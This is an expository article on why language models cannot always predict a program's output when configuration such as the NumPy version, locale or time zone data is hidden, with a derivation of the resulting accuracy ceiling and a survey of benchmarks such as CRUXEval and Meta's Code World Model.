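# Whether a language model can predict the output of a program that depends on configuration it has not seen

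## What a program's output depends on, and what a model is shown

Output prediction is the task of stating what a program will print or return without running it. Programmers do this when they read code, and researchers now set the same task for language models, which are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to predict which piece of text comes next. Much of that text is code, and it also includes manuals, bug reports and copied terminal sessions, so a model can often predict a short program's output correctly.

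A language model answers using what it learned in training, which is stored in parameters that then stay fixed, and the prompt, which is the text that a user or a surrounding program supplies along with the question. Without tools, it has no access to the machine that will run the code. Yet many programs give different results on different machines, and the cause is often not in the code.

### Why anyone predicts output instead of running the code

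Running a program usually shows what it prints, but there are several reasons to predict the output instead. *SURGE* (Lyu, Huang and Liang, 2025), a benchmark of 1,160 problems that tests whether language models can substitute for code execution, describes some of them. Scientific simulations can take too much time and computing power to run every variant. Untrusted code may harm the machine that executes it. Some programs need a very specific environment that isn't available. Prediction is also useful in reinforcement learning, where a model improves by collecting rewards. Another language model often assigns those rewards, and it can hardly grade code without some idea of what the code would do.

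A language world model predicts more than the result of one program. It is a language model used or trained to predict, as text, how an environment such as a terminal responds to an action. Given the history and the next command, it writes what the screen would show. Its prompt can include an initial state, which describes the machine before the first action, for example its operating system, installed packages and free disk space. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) built one for terminals and six other environments. Their reasons include irreversible operations and proprietary systems that outsiders cannot run, and they deny that saving money is the point.

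These motives differ in how much of the configuration the predictor can be shown. Someone who distrusts a downloaded script but owns the computer can list the installed versions without running the script and put the list in the prompt. That list may be unavailable for a private system at another company or a machine that does not exist yet.

### Program, input, configuration and output

The dependence fits in one formula:

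y = f(p, x, c)

The program p is the text of the code. The input x is the data given with the code in the question, such as the arguments of a function or the lines that a user types. The output y is what the program prints or returns, including error messages and warnings. The configuration c is everything else that can change y, such as versions of the language and its libraries, settings, environment variables (named values that the operating system passes to a program), files, permissions and hardware. The function f represents the rules by which computers turn p, x and c into y. It covers every version, and c determines which version's rules apply.

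If a program reads a file, the file's contents are part of x when the question includes them and part of c otherwise. If a program draws random numbers or reads the clock, the state of the random number generator and the time of day also count as part of c. With this convention, the same p, x and c always give the same y.

For many programs, c hardly matters. Adding 2 and 3 in Python gives 5 on any working installation. By contrast, the output of `print(np.__version__)` is purely configuration, because the line prints the installed version of NumPy, the usual Python library for numerical arrays. Even a skilled reader of code cannot work out the version from that line.

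The code or the question sometimes contains clues about the configuration. NumPy's migration guide lists `np.float_` among the names removed in NumPy 2.0. If a user asks about a script that uses `np.float_` and adds that it ran without errors this morning, a model that knows about the removal can infer that the machine has NumPy 1. The term hidden configuration therefore covers only the part of c that the predictor neither receives nor can infer from what it receives.

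### One line of code with two correct answers

The following expression will serve as the running example:

`np.uint8(100) + 200`

The type `uint8` is an 8-bit unsigned integer, so it can hold whole numbers from 0 to 255. The 200 is an ordinary Python integer, which can be as large as memory permits. Before NumPy can add the two, it must choose a type for the result, which its documentation calls promotion.

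Under NumPy 1, adding the Python integer to the lone `uint8` value produced the system's default integer type, usually one of 64 bits, which has ample room for the answer, 300. *NEP 50* (Berg, 2021), a formal proposal for changing NumPy, set out a simpler rule in which the Python number adapts to the NumPy type, whatever the number's value. The 200 becomes a `uint8`, and so does the sum. But 300 in binary is 1 0010 1100, which has nine digits, and an 8-bit type keeps only the last eight. Dropping the leading digit subtracts 256 and leaves 44. NumPy adopted the proposal in version 2.0, which its release notes describe as the first major release since 2006. The same line now gives 44 and an overflow warning.

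Debian's *nep-0050-scalar-promotion.rst*, a copy of the final text that ships with the Linux distribution Debian, lists old and new results side by side. It annotates this very case as "One of the most dangerous changes maybe." A few of the proposal's examples show how irregular the pattern looks from outside:

| Expression | NumPy 1 | NumPy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| `np.uint8(100) + 200` | 300 | 44, with a warning |
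| `np.array([100], dtype=np.uint8) + 200` | array holding 44 | array holding 44 |
| `np.uint8(1) + 300` | 301 | error |
| `np.float32(1/3) == 1/3` | False | True |

If the 100 is in an array, the result is the same in both versions, because NumPy 1 already kept the array's `uint8` type whenever the Python number fit in it. Raising the Python number to 300 makes NumPy 2 raise an error instead of returning a wrong-looking sum, because 300 doesn't fit in a `uint8`.

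The case that worried Berg most looks harmless. A program stores small numbers in a `uint8` array to save memory, takes out one element, say 10, and later multiplies it by 100. NumPy 1 gave 1000, but NumPy 2 gives 232, which is 1000 minus three times 256. The line that set the type may be in a different file from the multiplication.

Now suppose that a language model can reproduce both rules and makes no arithmetic errors. A user pastes `np.uint8(100) + 200` and asks for the output. With default settings, the output is 300 on a machine with NumPy 1.26 and 44 on a machine with NumPy 2.2. The model receives only the prompt, which is the same in both cases, so whichever number it gives will be wrong for one of the machines.

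The model could reply that the result is 300 under NumPy 1 and 44 under NumPy 2. That reply is correct and may well be what the user needs, but it is not a single-answer prediction, meaning one output that somebody can compare with what the machine prints. For single answers, hidden configuration imposes an accuracy ceiling, the highest accuracy that any predictor can reach with the information it receives.

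### Three kinds of missing fact

The NumPy line is an example of output that depends on an unknown version. This also happens in languages other than Python. For one part of *SURGE*, Lyu and colleagues collected C++ snippets from textbooks and online sources and ran each one with two compilers, four editions of the language standard and five levels of optimization. They kept only the snippets whose output varied, and ended up with 200 problems. The output of these programs depends on the build command, which the source file may not record.

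A local setting or file can change a program's output even when every software version is known. The Unix command `sort` puts lines of text in an order that depends on the locale, the setting for language and region, according to the manual for its package, GNU coreutils (2026). If a file contains the lines "Zebra" and "apple", `sort` puts "Zebra" first under the setting `LC_ALL=C`, because it compares raw byte values, in which capitals come before lowercase letters. Under the common American English setting it ignores case, so "apple" comes first. When a user filed a bug report about the order in which `sort` had listed some file names, GNU (2019) replied that the locale was the likely cause and that `sort` was working as intended.

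The running example also depends on a local setting. In NumPy 1.24, developers who wanted to test the new rule early could set the environment variable `NPY_PROMOTION_STATE` to `weak`, which made `np.uint8(100) + 200` give 44, as it does in NumPy 2. NumPy removed the option in version 2.2. So the results of 300 under NumPy 1 and 44 under NumPy 2 assume default settings, and a model that learns only the version number still doesn't know everything the output depends on.

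Version and setting can also interact. When a Python program opens a text file without naming an encoding (the scheme that maps bytes to characters), Python uses a default that has long depended on the platform. If a file contains only "é" in UTF-8, which encodes it as two bytes, a program that counts the characters prints 1 on a machine that defaults to UTF-8 and 2 on a Windows machine with the usual Western European default. A Python proposal makes UTF-8 the default everywhere from version 3.15, for which Python's documentation gives a release date of 9 October 2026. Users can turn that default off by setting the environment variable `PYTHONUTF8=0`. Predicting the count on that Windows machine therefore requires knowing the Python version and, if it is 3.15, whether the variable is set to 0.

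The remaining kind of missing fact is a change made after the model was trained. Every model has a knowledge cutoff, a date after which its training data contain little or nothing. The AI company Anthropic tells users in *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* that its models may not know about anything after that date. Time zones make a good test because governments change them at short notice. In 2026 the Canadian province of Alberta decided to stop changing its clocks and stay six hours behind Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) all year. Lane (2026), in *Update time zone data files to tzdata release 2026c*, a note to developers of the database system PostgreSQL, dates the move to 18 June and says it first affects clocks on 1 November. IANA (2026), which publishes the time zone database that most operating systems use, added the new rule in release 2026c.

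A program that converts 18:00 UTC on 1 December 2026 to local time in Edmonton, Alberta, should output 12:00, because Alberta changed its time zone rule in June 2026. Under the old rule, Edmonton would have been seven hours behind UTC and the output would have been 11:00. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the documentation page for its most capable model, gives a knowledge cutoff of 30 April 2026, so the model can have learned at most that Alberta planned the change. It is more likely to know about a similar change in neighbouring British Columbia, which IANA's *Time Zone Database Release 2026b* (2026) dates to 9 March. For Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic lists both a "reliable knowledge cutoff" and a "training data cutoff". Both are June 2026, the same month as Alberta's change, so one can't tell from those dates alone whether the model knows the new rule.

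Even a model with information about the new law may get the conversion wrong. A computer takes its time zone rules from its own copy of the database, and OMG! Ubuntu (2026), a news site about the Ubuntu operating system, points out that a machine without the update will keep applying the old rules. On such a machine the program prints 11:00, so the outdated model is right by accident and the model that uses the new law to answer 12:00 is wrong. To predict the output reliably, a model needs information about both the law and whether that particular computer has the update.

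### Three causes of a wrong prediction

If a model predicts 300 for `np.uint8(100) + 200` and the machine prints 44, at least three different things may have gone wrong. The formula distinguishes them.

The model may have reasoned incorrectly even though the prompt included p, x, c, the version number and the promotion rule. It may have tracked the type incorrectly or failed to account for the fact that 8 bits can only hold values up to 255. Longer programs create far more opportunities for such errors, in loops, nested conditions and variables that change many times.

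Or the model may not have known NumPy 2's rule, and so applied the old behaviour it had learned in training even though the prompt specified NumPy 2. This is a gap in knowledge of f. Training on newer data or including a page of documentation in the prompt can close it.

The model may instead have learned both rules but had no information about which machine the question concerned, so the gap is in c. A larger model or more careful reasoning does not help, because the missing fact is about one computer and nothing in the prompt indicates it. Someone has to inspect the machine or let the model inspect it.

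An experimenter can find out which of the three occurred by adding information to the prompt in steps. A single wrong answer is not enough to distinguish them, and a benchmark that reports only the share of correct answers counts all three alike. The experimenter first adds the line "NumPy 2.2, default settings". If the model now answers 44, it lacked the version. If it still answers 300, the experimenter adds the promotion rule in words. A switch to 44 then suggests that the model did not know the rule, or at least failed to recall it unprompted. If the model still answers 300, its reasoning is at fault.

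## The highest accuracy that the available information allows

A missing fact about the machine lowers the highest possible accuracy by the same amount for every model, whereas models differ in how often they reason badly or lack a rule. One can calculate this reduction without testing any model, using only what the program prints under each configuration and how common each configuration is.

### Deriving the ceiling

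Let s be everything the predictor receives. It always includes the program p and the input x, and may include parts of the configuration c, such as a version number. Many configurations can fit the same s. P(c | s) is the probability that the machine has configuration c, given s. One can read it as the fraction of machines that have configuration c, among all machines about which somebody might send exactly this prompt.

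Each configuration yields one output. The probability of an output is the total probability of the configurations that yield it:

P(y | s) = sum of P(c | s) over every c with f(p, x, c) = y

A predictor that answers y is right with probability P(y | s), so its best answer is whichever output has the largest total. Choosing at random among several answers can't beat this, because the resulting accuracy is a weighted average of their probabilities, and no weighted average exceeds its largest term. For a single prompt, the highest possible accuracy is therefore max_y P(y | s), the largest of the totals. A set of questions contains many prompts, and its ceiling is the average:

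accuracy ceiling = average over s of max_y P(y | s)

Statisticians usually work with 100% minus the highest achievable accuracy, which they call the Bayes error. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025), a paper on making data useless for training, gives the same formula and calls the result the "minimal inevitable error of any classifier". *Probabilistic Consistency in Machine Learning and Its Connection to Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) makes the corresponding point about a single case, that the choice of which inputs a classifier receives limits how confident anyone can be in a label.

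The derivation assumes that the predictor gives one output and that a grader marks it right or wrong. (For the NumPy line, suppose that the grader compares the number and ignores the warning.) It also assumes that the probabilities refer to a specific population of machines, so the same prompt can have different ceilings for university laptops and for machines in a company's data centre. Finally, it assumes that the predictor learns about the machine only through s. If the predictor can run a command on the machine, the command's output becomes part of s and the ceiling must be recalculated.

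The formula also describes an ideal predictor, with complete information about the rules in f and the frequency of each configuration, and unlimited time to compute. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) distinguish this ideal predictor from the one a learning algorithm produces. Limits on the type of model and on its training data can make the learned predictor less accurate than the ideal one.

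If every configuration that fits s leads to the same output, that output has probability 1 and the ceiling is 100%. The array form of the running example, `np.array([100], dtype=np.uint8) + 200`, is such a case if only the NumPy version is hidden. It gives an array holding 44 under both major versions, and according to NumPy's documentation, the overflow warning appears only for single values, not for arrays.

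The highest possible accuracy is below 100% when two configurations that could each be the real one lead to different outputs. *Cause-and-effect approach to turbulence forecasting* (2025) applies a similar theorem to fluids. A perfect forecast is possible only if the inputs fully determine the outcome, and when some of the necessary information is missing, an error remains whatever the model. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) defines a good world model as one that must first recover all information about the hidden state from what it observes. A language model cannot do this when it receives the same prompt for two machines with different NumPy versions.

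*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit on accuracy in a small case, using a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two words before it. The sentence "She lost it and was completely out of" should end with "her mind", and the same sentence beginning with "He" should end with "his mind". The model uses only "out of" to predict the next word, so if the two sentences are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time.

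### Working the numbers

Suppose 70% of the relevant machines run NumPy 2 and 30% run NumPy 1, all with default settings. (The shares here and below are invented for illustration.) Then `np.uint8(100) + 200` outputs 44 with probability 0.7 and 300 with probability 0.3, so the best single answer is 44, which is right on 70% of the machines.

Even with these shares available, a predictor can lose accuracy by giving answers in the same proportions. If it answers 44 in 70% of its replies and 300 in the other 30%, regardless of the machine, its accuracy is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%. This matters for language models because they commonly generate words by sampling randomly from their own probabilities.

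Now let the program do a second thing. After the sum, it sorts the lines "Zebra" and "apple" with the Unix `sort` command and prints whichever comes first. On 80% of machines the language setting is American English, and on 20% it is `LC_ALL=C`. If the setting is independent of the NumPy version, there are four possible outputs:

| NumPy | Language setting | Output | Share of machines |
|---|---|---|---|
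| 2 | American English | 44, apple | 56% |
| 2 | `LC_ALL=C` | 44, Zebra | 14% |
| 1 | American English | 300, apple | 24% |
| 1 | `LC_ALL=C` | 300, Zebra | 6% |

The highest possible accuracy is now 56%, although it would be 70% or 80% if only one of the facts were unknown. If a program depends on ten independent settings that each have their usual value on 90% of machines, and every combination produces a different output, the most likely output has a probability of 0.9^10, or about 35%.

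That last figure depends heavily on its assumptions. If the ten settings always change together, perhaps because they come from the same installation image, the usual output appears on 90% of machines and the ceiling is 90%. The ceiling is also about 90% if the settings are independent but each takes its usual value on 99% of machines. Different configurations also often produce the same output. If the question about the NumPy line is only whether the sum is even, the ceiling returns to 100%, because 44 and 300 are both even.

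Averaging over prompts can make the problem look small. Suppose 90 of a benchmark's 100 programs print the same thing on every machine, and the other ten behave like the NumPy line, where the best guess is right 70% of the time. The highest possible accuracy is then 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 70%, or 97%. A model with that score still gets three in ten answers wrong on the programs whose output depends on the machine.

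If the prompt includes the version number, NumPy 1 and NumPy 2 machines have different prompts, each with only one possible output, so the average ceiling for the NumPy line is 0.7 × 100% + 0.3 × 100%, or 100%. For the program with four outputs, adding only the version raises the ceiling from 56% to 80%, and adding only the language setting raises it to 70%. Extra information can't lower the average ceiling, because an ideal predictor could ignore it.

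*MLE-World* (2026) applies this to the output of machine learning experiments. Its predictor, a language model, receives the program, the installed packages and their versions, a time limit, and an overview of the data files. The overview includes column summaries and a few example values but not every row, so the maximum accuracy is still below 100% for printed results that depend on the exact data.

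### The same machine gets the same wrong answer

When the configuration is hidden, a predictor with 70% accuracy overall can be wrong every time for some users and right every time for the rest. For example, a predictor that always answers 44 is right on a NumPy 2 machine and wrong on a NumPy 1 machine, so someone with NumPy 1 who asks about twenty lines of this sort will get twenty wrong answers. Hüllermeier and Waegeman make a related point about medicine, where a patient wants to know how reliable a test result is in her own case and has little use for the average.

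Asking the model again doesn't help when it lacks a configuration detail such as a version number, because the detail is missing from every attempt. Repetition can correct slips in reasoning, since separate attempts often go wrong in different places and the correct answer may win a majority vote.

Voting can also lower accuracy for the minority of users. The model that samples its answers replies 44 with probability 0.7 and 300 with probability 0.3, so on a NumPy 1 machine a single attempt is right 30% of the time. If the user takes the majority of five attempts, this falls to about 16%. On NumPy 2 machines the same vote raises accuracy from 70% to about 84%, so accuracy over all machines rises from 58% to 63%. As the number of votes grows, overall accuracy approaches a limit of 70%, and NumPy 1 users almost never get a correct answer.

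Replacing some of the votes with votes from other models does not change the maximum accuracy if all the models receive the same prompt. The models may assume different versions, and their disagreement could alert a user that information is missing. But agreement proves little, because several models can make the same assumption.

A model's later predictions can fit its earlier ones and still be wrong. In *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, Long, Chen and colleagues (2026) had one language model play ALFWorld, a household text game, while another simulated the game. With a directly prompted simulator, the player completed 97% of its tasks, but only 3% succeeded when the researchers replayed the same actions in the real game. In one example, the player used a `put` command that the game doesn't support. The simulator predicted that the object was in place, and its later predictions were consistent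 with that error.

Some of those failures may reflect poor knowledge of the game's rules rather than hidden facts about its state. Either way, the player could not detect the problem, because the simulator was its only source of information. When Long and colleagues gave the simulator a structured record of behaviour from past games and had it track the current state, success in the simulation fell to 88%, but success on replay rose to 85% of tasks. They note that the accuracy of such a simulation is still limited by what the recorded sessions show.

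A single observation from the real machine can stop the model from repeating the same error. If the NumPy 1 user runs the line once and reports 300, that result identifies the version, assuming default settings, and the model can use it to predict the other nineteen lines.

### When the machines change after training

The ideal predictor uses today's shares. A trained model has at best the shares from when its training data were collected, and its accuracy may fall below the ideal predictor's for that reason alone.

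Suppose that only 30% of machines had NumPy 2 at the time of training. The best answer was then 300, and a model that learned to give it was right on 70% of machines. Since then, users have upgraded, and 70% of machines now have NumPy 2. The model still answers 300 and is right on 30%. The ceiling is 70%, as it was at the time of training, but it now belongs to the other answer. (In between, when the versions were equally common, it was 50%.)

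Of the resulting 70% error rate, 30 points come from hidden configuration, and only information about the particular machine will remove them. The other 40 points come from the model's outdated estimate of how many machines run each NumPy version. Retraining would fix that, and so might stating in the prompt that most machines now run NumPy 2, even without information about the user's machine.

The model's confidence becomes outdated too. A model that learned the old shares accurately would still report 70% confidence in 300, which is now far too high. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare this to estimating the bias of a coin that somebody may replace between tosses. They add that new outcomes can appear, as when a toss can suddenly count as invalid. In such cases, they argue, even judging one's own uncertainty becomes difficult, if not impossible. A time zone rule adopted after the knowledge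 cutoff can create a new outcome in this way. The correct output may have had almost no probability in the model's training data, which is a bigger problem than a poor estimate of how common it is.

### Limits that remain on a fully known machine

The accuracy ceiling is easy to confuse with older results in computer science about what no one can predict. The best known is about the halting problem: Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. Rice's theorem, from Henry Gordon Rice's 1951 doctoral dissertation, extends this to every non-trivial property of what programs do, meaning any property that some programs have and others lack, such as whether a program ever prints 44.

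Both theorems hold even when the configuration is completely known. They rule out any single method that works for all programs, but many individual programs are still easy to predict. The accuracy ceiling, by contrast, can apply to a line as short as `np.uint8(100) + 200`, which always halts almost immediately. Anyone who knows the NumPy version can work out its result on paper.

The remedies differ as well. Running a program that stops after an hour will show that it stops, and a faster computer will show this sooner, but no amount of computing reveals the NumPy version on somebody else's machine. A complete list of installed packages would supply the version but would not help determine whether an intricate search will ever end.

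If the halting question has a time limit of an hour, one can in principle answer it by running the program for an hour on the machine concerned. The answer may then depend on the configuration, because the speed of the hardware matters. A predictor with no information about the processor could therefore have a maximum accuracy below 100% on whether the program will finish in time, even if the program plainly halts eventually.

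Some outputs cannot be predicted in practice even though the rules and the configuration determine them. Kalai and colleagues give the example of decrypting a message without the key, which may require more computation than any predictor could perform. The ceiling does not account for the computation a prediction requires, so a program whose output is the same on every machine has a ceiling of 100% even if no existing model can reach it.

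True randomness is different again. The configuration already covers most "random" numbers in software, which come from a formula and a stored starting value. Some hardware, however, generates bits from electrical noise. Those bits don't exist until the program asks for them, so nobody can find them by inspecting the machine beforehand. If a program prints one such bit and both values are equally likely, the ceiling is 50% however much the predictor knows about the machine. (The formula y = f(p, x, c) would need the noise as a further argument.)

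Hüllermeier and Waegeman use two examples to distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Uncertainty about a coin toss is aleatoric, because it comes from chance and no further information removes it. Not knowing whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from ignorance and which a dictionary would remove. Hidden configuration seems to be both. For a model that receives only the prompt, the NumPy version is effectively random, with some versions more likely than others, but the owner of the machine can quickly look it up.

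They answer that the distinction depends on how one sets up the problem. In their example, two groups of points overlap when one measures a single feature but separate cleanly when one adds a second, so the uncertainty in the overlap is irreducible only while the set of features stays fixed. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, draws the practical conclusion that collecting more examples reduces epistemic uncertainty and measuring more features of each example reduces aleatoric uncertainty. For the NumPy line, more training examples would teach a model how common each version is, but the model would still need the version number, which corresponds to the second feature, to identify the version on this machine.

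### Replies other than a single answer

The accuracy limit applies to predictions that give a single answer, and a model can often help the user more with another kind of reply. For example, it can state a condition by giving the result for each NumPy version. That answer is correct on every machine with default settings, but the user has to know or check the version to use it.

Conditional answers become unwieldy as the number of settings grows. Ten settings with two values each make 1,024 combinations. The approach works best when only a few settings affect the output and the model can identify them. To identify them, the model has to know the rules that determine the output, but it doesn't need to know anything about the particular machine.

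A set of possible outputs, such as "either 44 or 300", is weaker because it leaves out which condition leads to which result. It can still be enough, for instance if the user would accept either output. In a simplified form of learning that Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe, a predictor keeps every hypothesis that fits the data and returns all the outcomes those hypotheses allow. It can give one answer only when they all allow the same single outcome. A predictor can do the same with configurations by computing f(p, x, c) for every c that fits s and reporting the distinct results.

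A predictor can shorten the set by leaving out unlikely outputs. In the example with two settings, "44, apple" and "300, apple" together cover 80% of machines, and adding "44, Zebra" raises this to 94%. For the ten independent settings, eleven outputs (the usual one and those with a single unusual setting) cover only about 74%, and covering 90% takes at least fifty. These percentages again describe the population as a whole, so a set that covers 94% of machines will never include the correct output for the other 6%.

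A model can avoid a wrong answer by replying "I don't know", but the usual way of grading discourages this. Kalai and colleagues prove that if a correct answer scores one point and everything else scores zero, abstaining is never the best choice, since any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used right-or-wrong grading. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions, deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer and giving zero for "I don't know". Answering then has a positive expected score only if the probability of being right is above t.

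At a threshold of 0.5, a wrong answer loses one point, so answering 44 to the NumPy question has an expected score of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and the ideal predictor should answer. At a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so the expected score is 0.7 − 2.7 = −2, and it should abstain. With ten hidden settings and a 35% ceiling on accuracy, it should abstain even at 0.5. Outside an exam, the right threshold depends on how serious a mistake would be.

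Declining to predict doesn't bring the user closer to the output unless the model explains why it can't. If the only missing fact is the NumPy version, the model can ask "Which version of NumPy do you have?" This takes one exchange, and the answer raises the highest possible accuracy to 100%. When several facts are missing, some answers raise it more than others. In the example with two settings, it is better to ask about the version first, because that answer raises the highest possible accuracy to 80%, while the answer about the language setting raises it only to 70%.

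Asking about missing configuration helps only if someone can answer, however. A language world model that stands in for an inaccessible system has to produce a screen of text at each step, and there may be no real machine to consult. The simulator by Long and colleagues at least treats an entry missing from its description of the state as unknown, rather than as evidence that the thing doesn't exist.

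### Whether a larger model can infer the configuration

One may object that real prompts usually include surrounding code, file paths, error messages and remarks by the user. A capable model might use clues in this material that people overlook, and perhaps larger models will infer which machine the program runs on.

This is partly right. Clues are part of s, so the formula already accounts for them in P(c | s). But how much a clue helps depends on how much more often it occurs under some configurations than others. A habit that is equally common among users of NumPy 1 and NumPy 2, such as naming a variable `x`, leaves the probabilities at 70% and 30%.

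Even a clue that is more common with one version may not improve accuracy. Suppose that a newer piece of Python syntax appears in 60% of scripts from NumPy 2 machines and 20% of those from NumPy 1 machines. Out of 100 machines, 42 with NumPy 2 and 6 with NumPy 1 will have scripts containing it. When the syntax is present, the probability of NumPy 2 rises from 70% to about 88%. When it is absent, 28 machines with NumPy 2 and 24 with NumPy 1 remain, so the probability falls to about 54%. The best answer is 44 in both cases, and it is right on 42 + 28 = 70 machines, the same number as without the clue.

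The model can now tell stronger predictions from weaker ones, and it can abstain or ask when the syntax is absent. But a clue raises the ceiling for single answers only if it is strong enough to change the best answer in some cases. If the syntax appears in 90% of NumPy 2 scripts and still in 20% of NumPy 1 scripts, the scripts without it come from 7 machines with NumPy 2 and 24 with NumPy 1. The best answer for those scripts is 300, and the ceiling rises to 63 + 24 = 87%.

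An informative feature reduces uncertainty on average, but it can make a particular case less certain. The weaker version of this clue lowered the best attainable accuracy from 70% to 54% for the script without the newer syntax. In an example from *JUCAL*, the known features make a property sale look almost impossible, but learning that the property is a Park Avenue penthouse brings the chance closer to even.

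Clues can also mislead a model that interprets them too simply. The name `np.float_` in a script is good evidence of NumPy 1 if the user adds that the script ran this morning, but much weaker evidence otherwise. People often ask about scripts that have just stopped working, such as an old script on a newly upgraded machine, where the correct prediction is an error message. P(c | s) describes the machines people ask about in such prompts, which may differ considerably from the machines that usually run such scripts.

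A larger model may recognize more clues and weigh them better, which brings its accuracy closer to the ceiling for the prompt it receives. A longer context window can raise the ceiling if the missing fact is somewhere in the text. Later models avoided the trigram model's difficulty this way, because "She" or "He" was already in the sentence. A longer window does not help with a prompt that consists only of `np.uint8(100) + 200`, because the missing fact is not in the text.

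## Experiments in which the model is shown everything it needs

When a prompt contains everything that determines a program's output, a model can in principle reach 100% accuracy. Any wrong prediction then comes from faulty reasoning or from a rule the model doesn't know. Most tests of output prediction are of this kind. A benchmark needs one correct answer per question, so its makers choose programs that give the same output on every machine.

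The results are therefore a best case for a model that has no information about the machine. Suppose a model gets 94% of simple programs right when nothing is hidden, and assumes the most common configuration when the configuration is hidden. If 70% of machines run NumPy 2, the model would predict the output of `np.uint8(100) + 200` correctly about 66% of the time (0.94 × 70%). Such a benchmark can measure the 94% but not the 70%, which depends on facts about machines that the benchmark leaves out by design.

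### Short functions with a single answer

The usual benchmark of this kind is CRUXEval, which Gu and colleagues published in 2024. Its output task has 800 items, each a short Python function with an input, and the model must state the return value. Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team (2025), in *CWM*, gives an example that, with the function and its variables renamed, looks like this:

```
def grow(start, steps):
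    total = start
    for k in range(steps):
        total += total * k
    return total

assert grow(1, 3) == ??
```

The model has to replace the question marks with a literal value, here 6. The function reads no files, imports no libraries and handles only small whole numbers, so it returns 6 on any working Python installation.

Meta's Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter model that the same team released in September 2025, scores 94.3% on the output task when it first writes out its reasoning in ordinary language and 66.6% when it has to answer immediately. Written reasoning removes about five sixths of its errors, even though the prompt contains the same facts in both cases.

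### Predicting a program line by line

The Code World Model can also predict the intermediate steps. An execution trace is a record of a program's run that lists each line as Python executes it, together with the values of the variables at that moment. For `grow(1, 3)` it looks like this:

| Variables before the line runs | Line that runs next |
|---|---|
| start = 1, steps = 3 | `total = start` |
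| total = 1 | `for k in range(steps)` |
| total = 1, k = 0 | `total += total * k` |
| total = 1, k = 0 | `for k in range(steps)` |
| total = 1, k = 1 | `total += total * k` |
| total = 2, k = 1 | `for k in range(steps)` |
| total = 2, k = 2 | `total += total * k` |
| total = 6, k = 2 | `for k in range(steps)` |
| total = 6, k = 2 | `return total` |

(After the first row, the table omits `start` and `steps`, which never change. The real format replaces every unchanged value with an ellipsis.)

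To produce training data, the Meta team ran more than 120 million Python functions and recorded traces of them. It also traced solutions to programming contests and the test suites of over 21,000 repository images, which are containers with a software project and its dependencies already installed. The model learned to continue these traces as text. It makes predictions without using a Python interpreter. Given the source code and the starting values, it writes the next line to run and the variables after that line, and repeats this until it reaches a return value. Each prediction becomes part of the text it uses to make the next one.

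On CRUXEval, 96.9% of the predicted states and 96.5% of the predicted lines in a trace matched the real ones exactly, and the final output was right in 88.0% of cases. Ordinary written reasoning is more accurate but longer, averaging 1,164 tokens (words or pieces of words) against 497 for a trace. Someone can also compare a trace with a real run to find the step where it went wrong.

The team tested whether the traces helped by training smaller models, with 8 billion parameters, on different mixtures of data. Adding traces raised the models' score on CRUXEval output prediction from 44.6% to 73.9%, but it did not help them fix real software bugs. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests that skill, the models solved 18.6% of the problems when trained without traces and 18.4% when trained with them.

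The training leaves out information that matters for programs that depend on their configuration. The traces record local variables but not global variables or external side effects, such as changes to files. The model learns to predict these traces "conditioned on the code only as context" (*CWM*). If one of the traced repositories had evaluated `np.uint8(100) + 200`, the trace would have contained 300 or 44, depending on the NumPy version in its container. Unless the code revealed the version, the model would have had no information to explain the result. From many such traces, it could learn at most how common each result was.

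The team also tested models on the halting problem, giving them 230 Python programs, half of which terminate, and asking whether each one ever stops. With written reasoning, both the Code World Model and Qwen3-32B, a model of the same size from Alibaba, judged about 94% correctly. Without it they scored 37% and 49% respectively, no better than answering "terminates" every time. The team had expected the task to be hard. They warn against reading too much into the result, because the programs are small and self-contained, and real software has hundreds or thousands of terminating loops for each endless one.

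### Long traces and strings

If each step of a trace has a 99% chance of being right and one mistake ruins the result, a 50-step trace is right only about 60% of the time. *Debugging Code World Models* (Rahmani, 2026) examined where the Code World Model fails and found that its errors are less uniform than this.

In his run of CRUXEval, the model predicted 85.0% of the 800 outputs correctly, and another 0.8% of the traces hit the limit of about 8,000 tokens. On 723 test cases from HumanEval, an older set of programming exercises, it got 91.4% right and hit the limit in 4.1%. The model has to write out the state at every step, so even a short function can produce a very long trace if it loops over every character of a text.

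The other failures were mostly about strings, which are pieces of text inside a program. Strings made up 46% of the correct outputs in CRUXEval but 73% of the model's wrong answers. To separate the type of data from the structure of the program, Rahmani tested functions nested inside one another, without loops or branches. When he nested five functions on numbers, lists, sets and other types of data apart from strings, the model got all 70 examples right. For strings he first selected 15 functions that the model handled well on their own, with an average accuracy of 95.3%, and then tested 100 random combinations at each depth:

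| Nested string functions | Correct |
|---|---|
| 2 | 75% |
| 3 | 58% |
| 4 | 39% |
| 5 | 25% |

If errors of this size were independent, accuracy at depth five would be about 79%, so something about combining the functions makes each one harder.

Rahmani's explanation is tokenization, the way a model's input is cut into tokens. The characters "-." form a single token when they stand alone, but that token doesn't occur in "a-.-.b", where the same characters fall into different tokens. A model that has to split this text at every "-." therefore cannot find the separator by matching tokens. Each string operation can shift the token boundaries again, which would explain why errors grow so quickly with depth. The comparison with numbers and lists fits this account but doesn't prove it, because string operations also differ from arithmetic in other ways.

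Long programs caused a different problem. Rahmani gave the Code World Model programs of 8 to 128 lines that only shuffled the values of five variables. Its accuracy collapsed beyond 64 lines, and that of OpenAI's GPT-5 also fell as the programs grew. The Code World Model usually went wrong by writing a next line that did not match the program, although the program was in the prompt, and every later state was then wrong too. When Rahmani inserted the correct line at each step and left only the variables to the model, it still had 90% accuracy after 128 steps. A simple script could supply those lines for a program without branches. If a program has conditions, however, the next line depends on the variables, so finding it generally requires running the program.

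### Rewriting a program without changing its output

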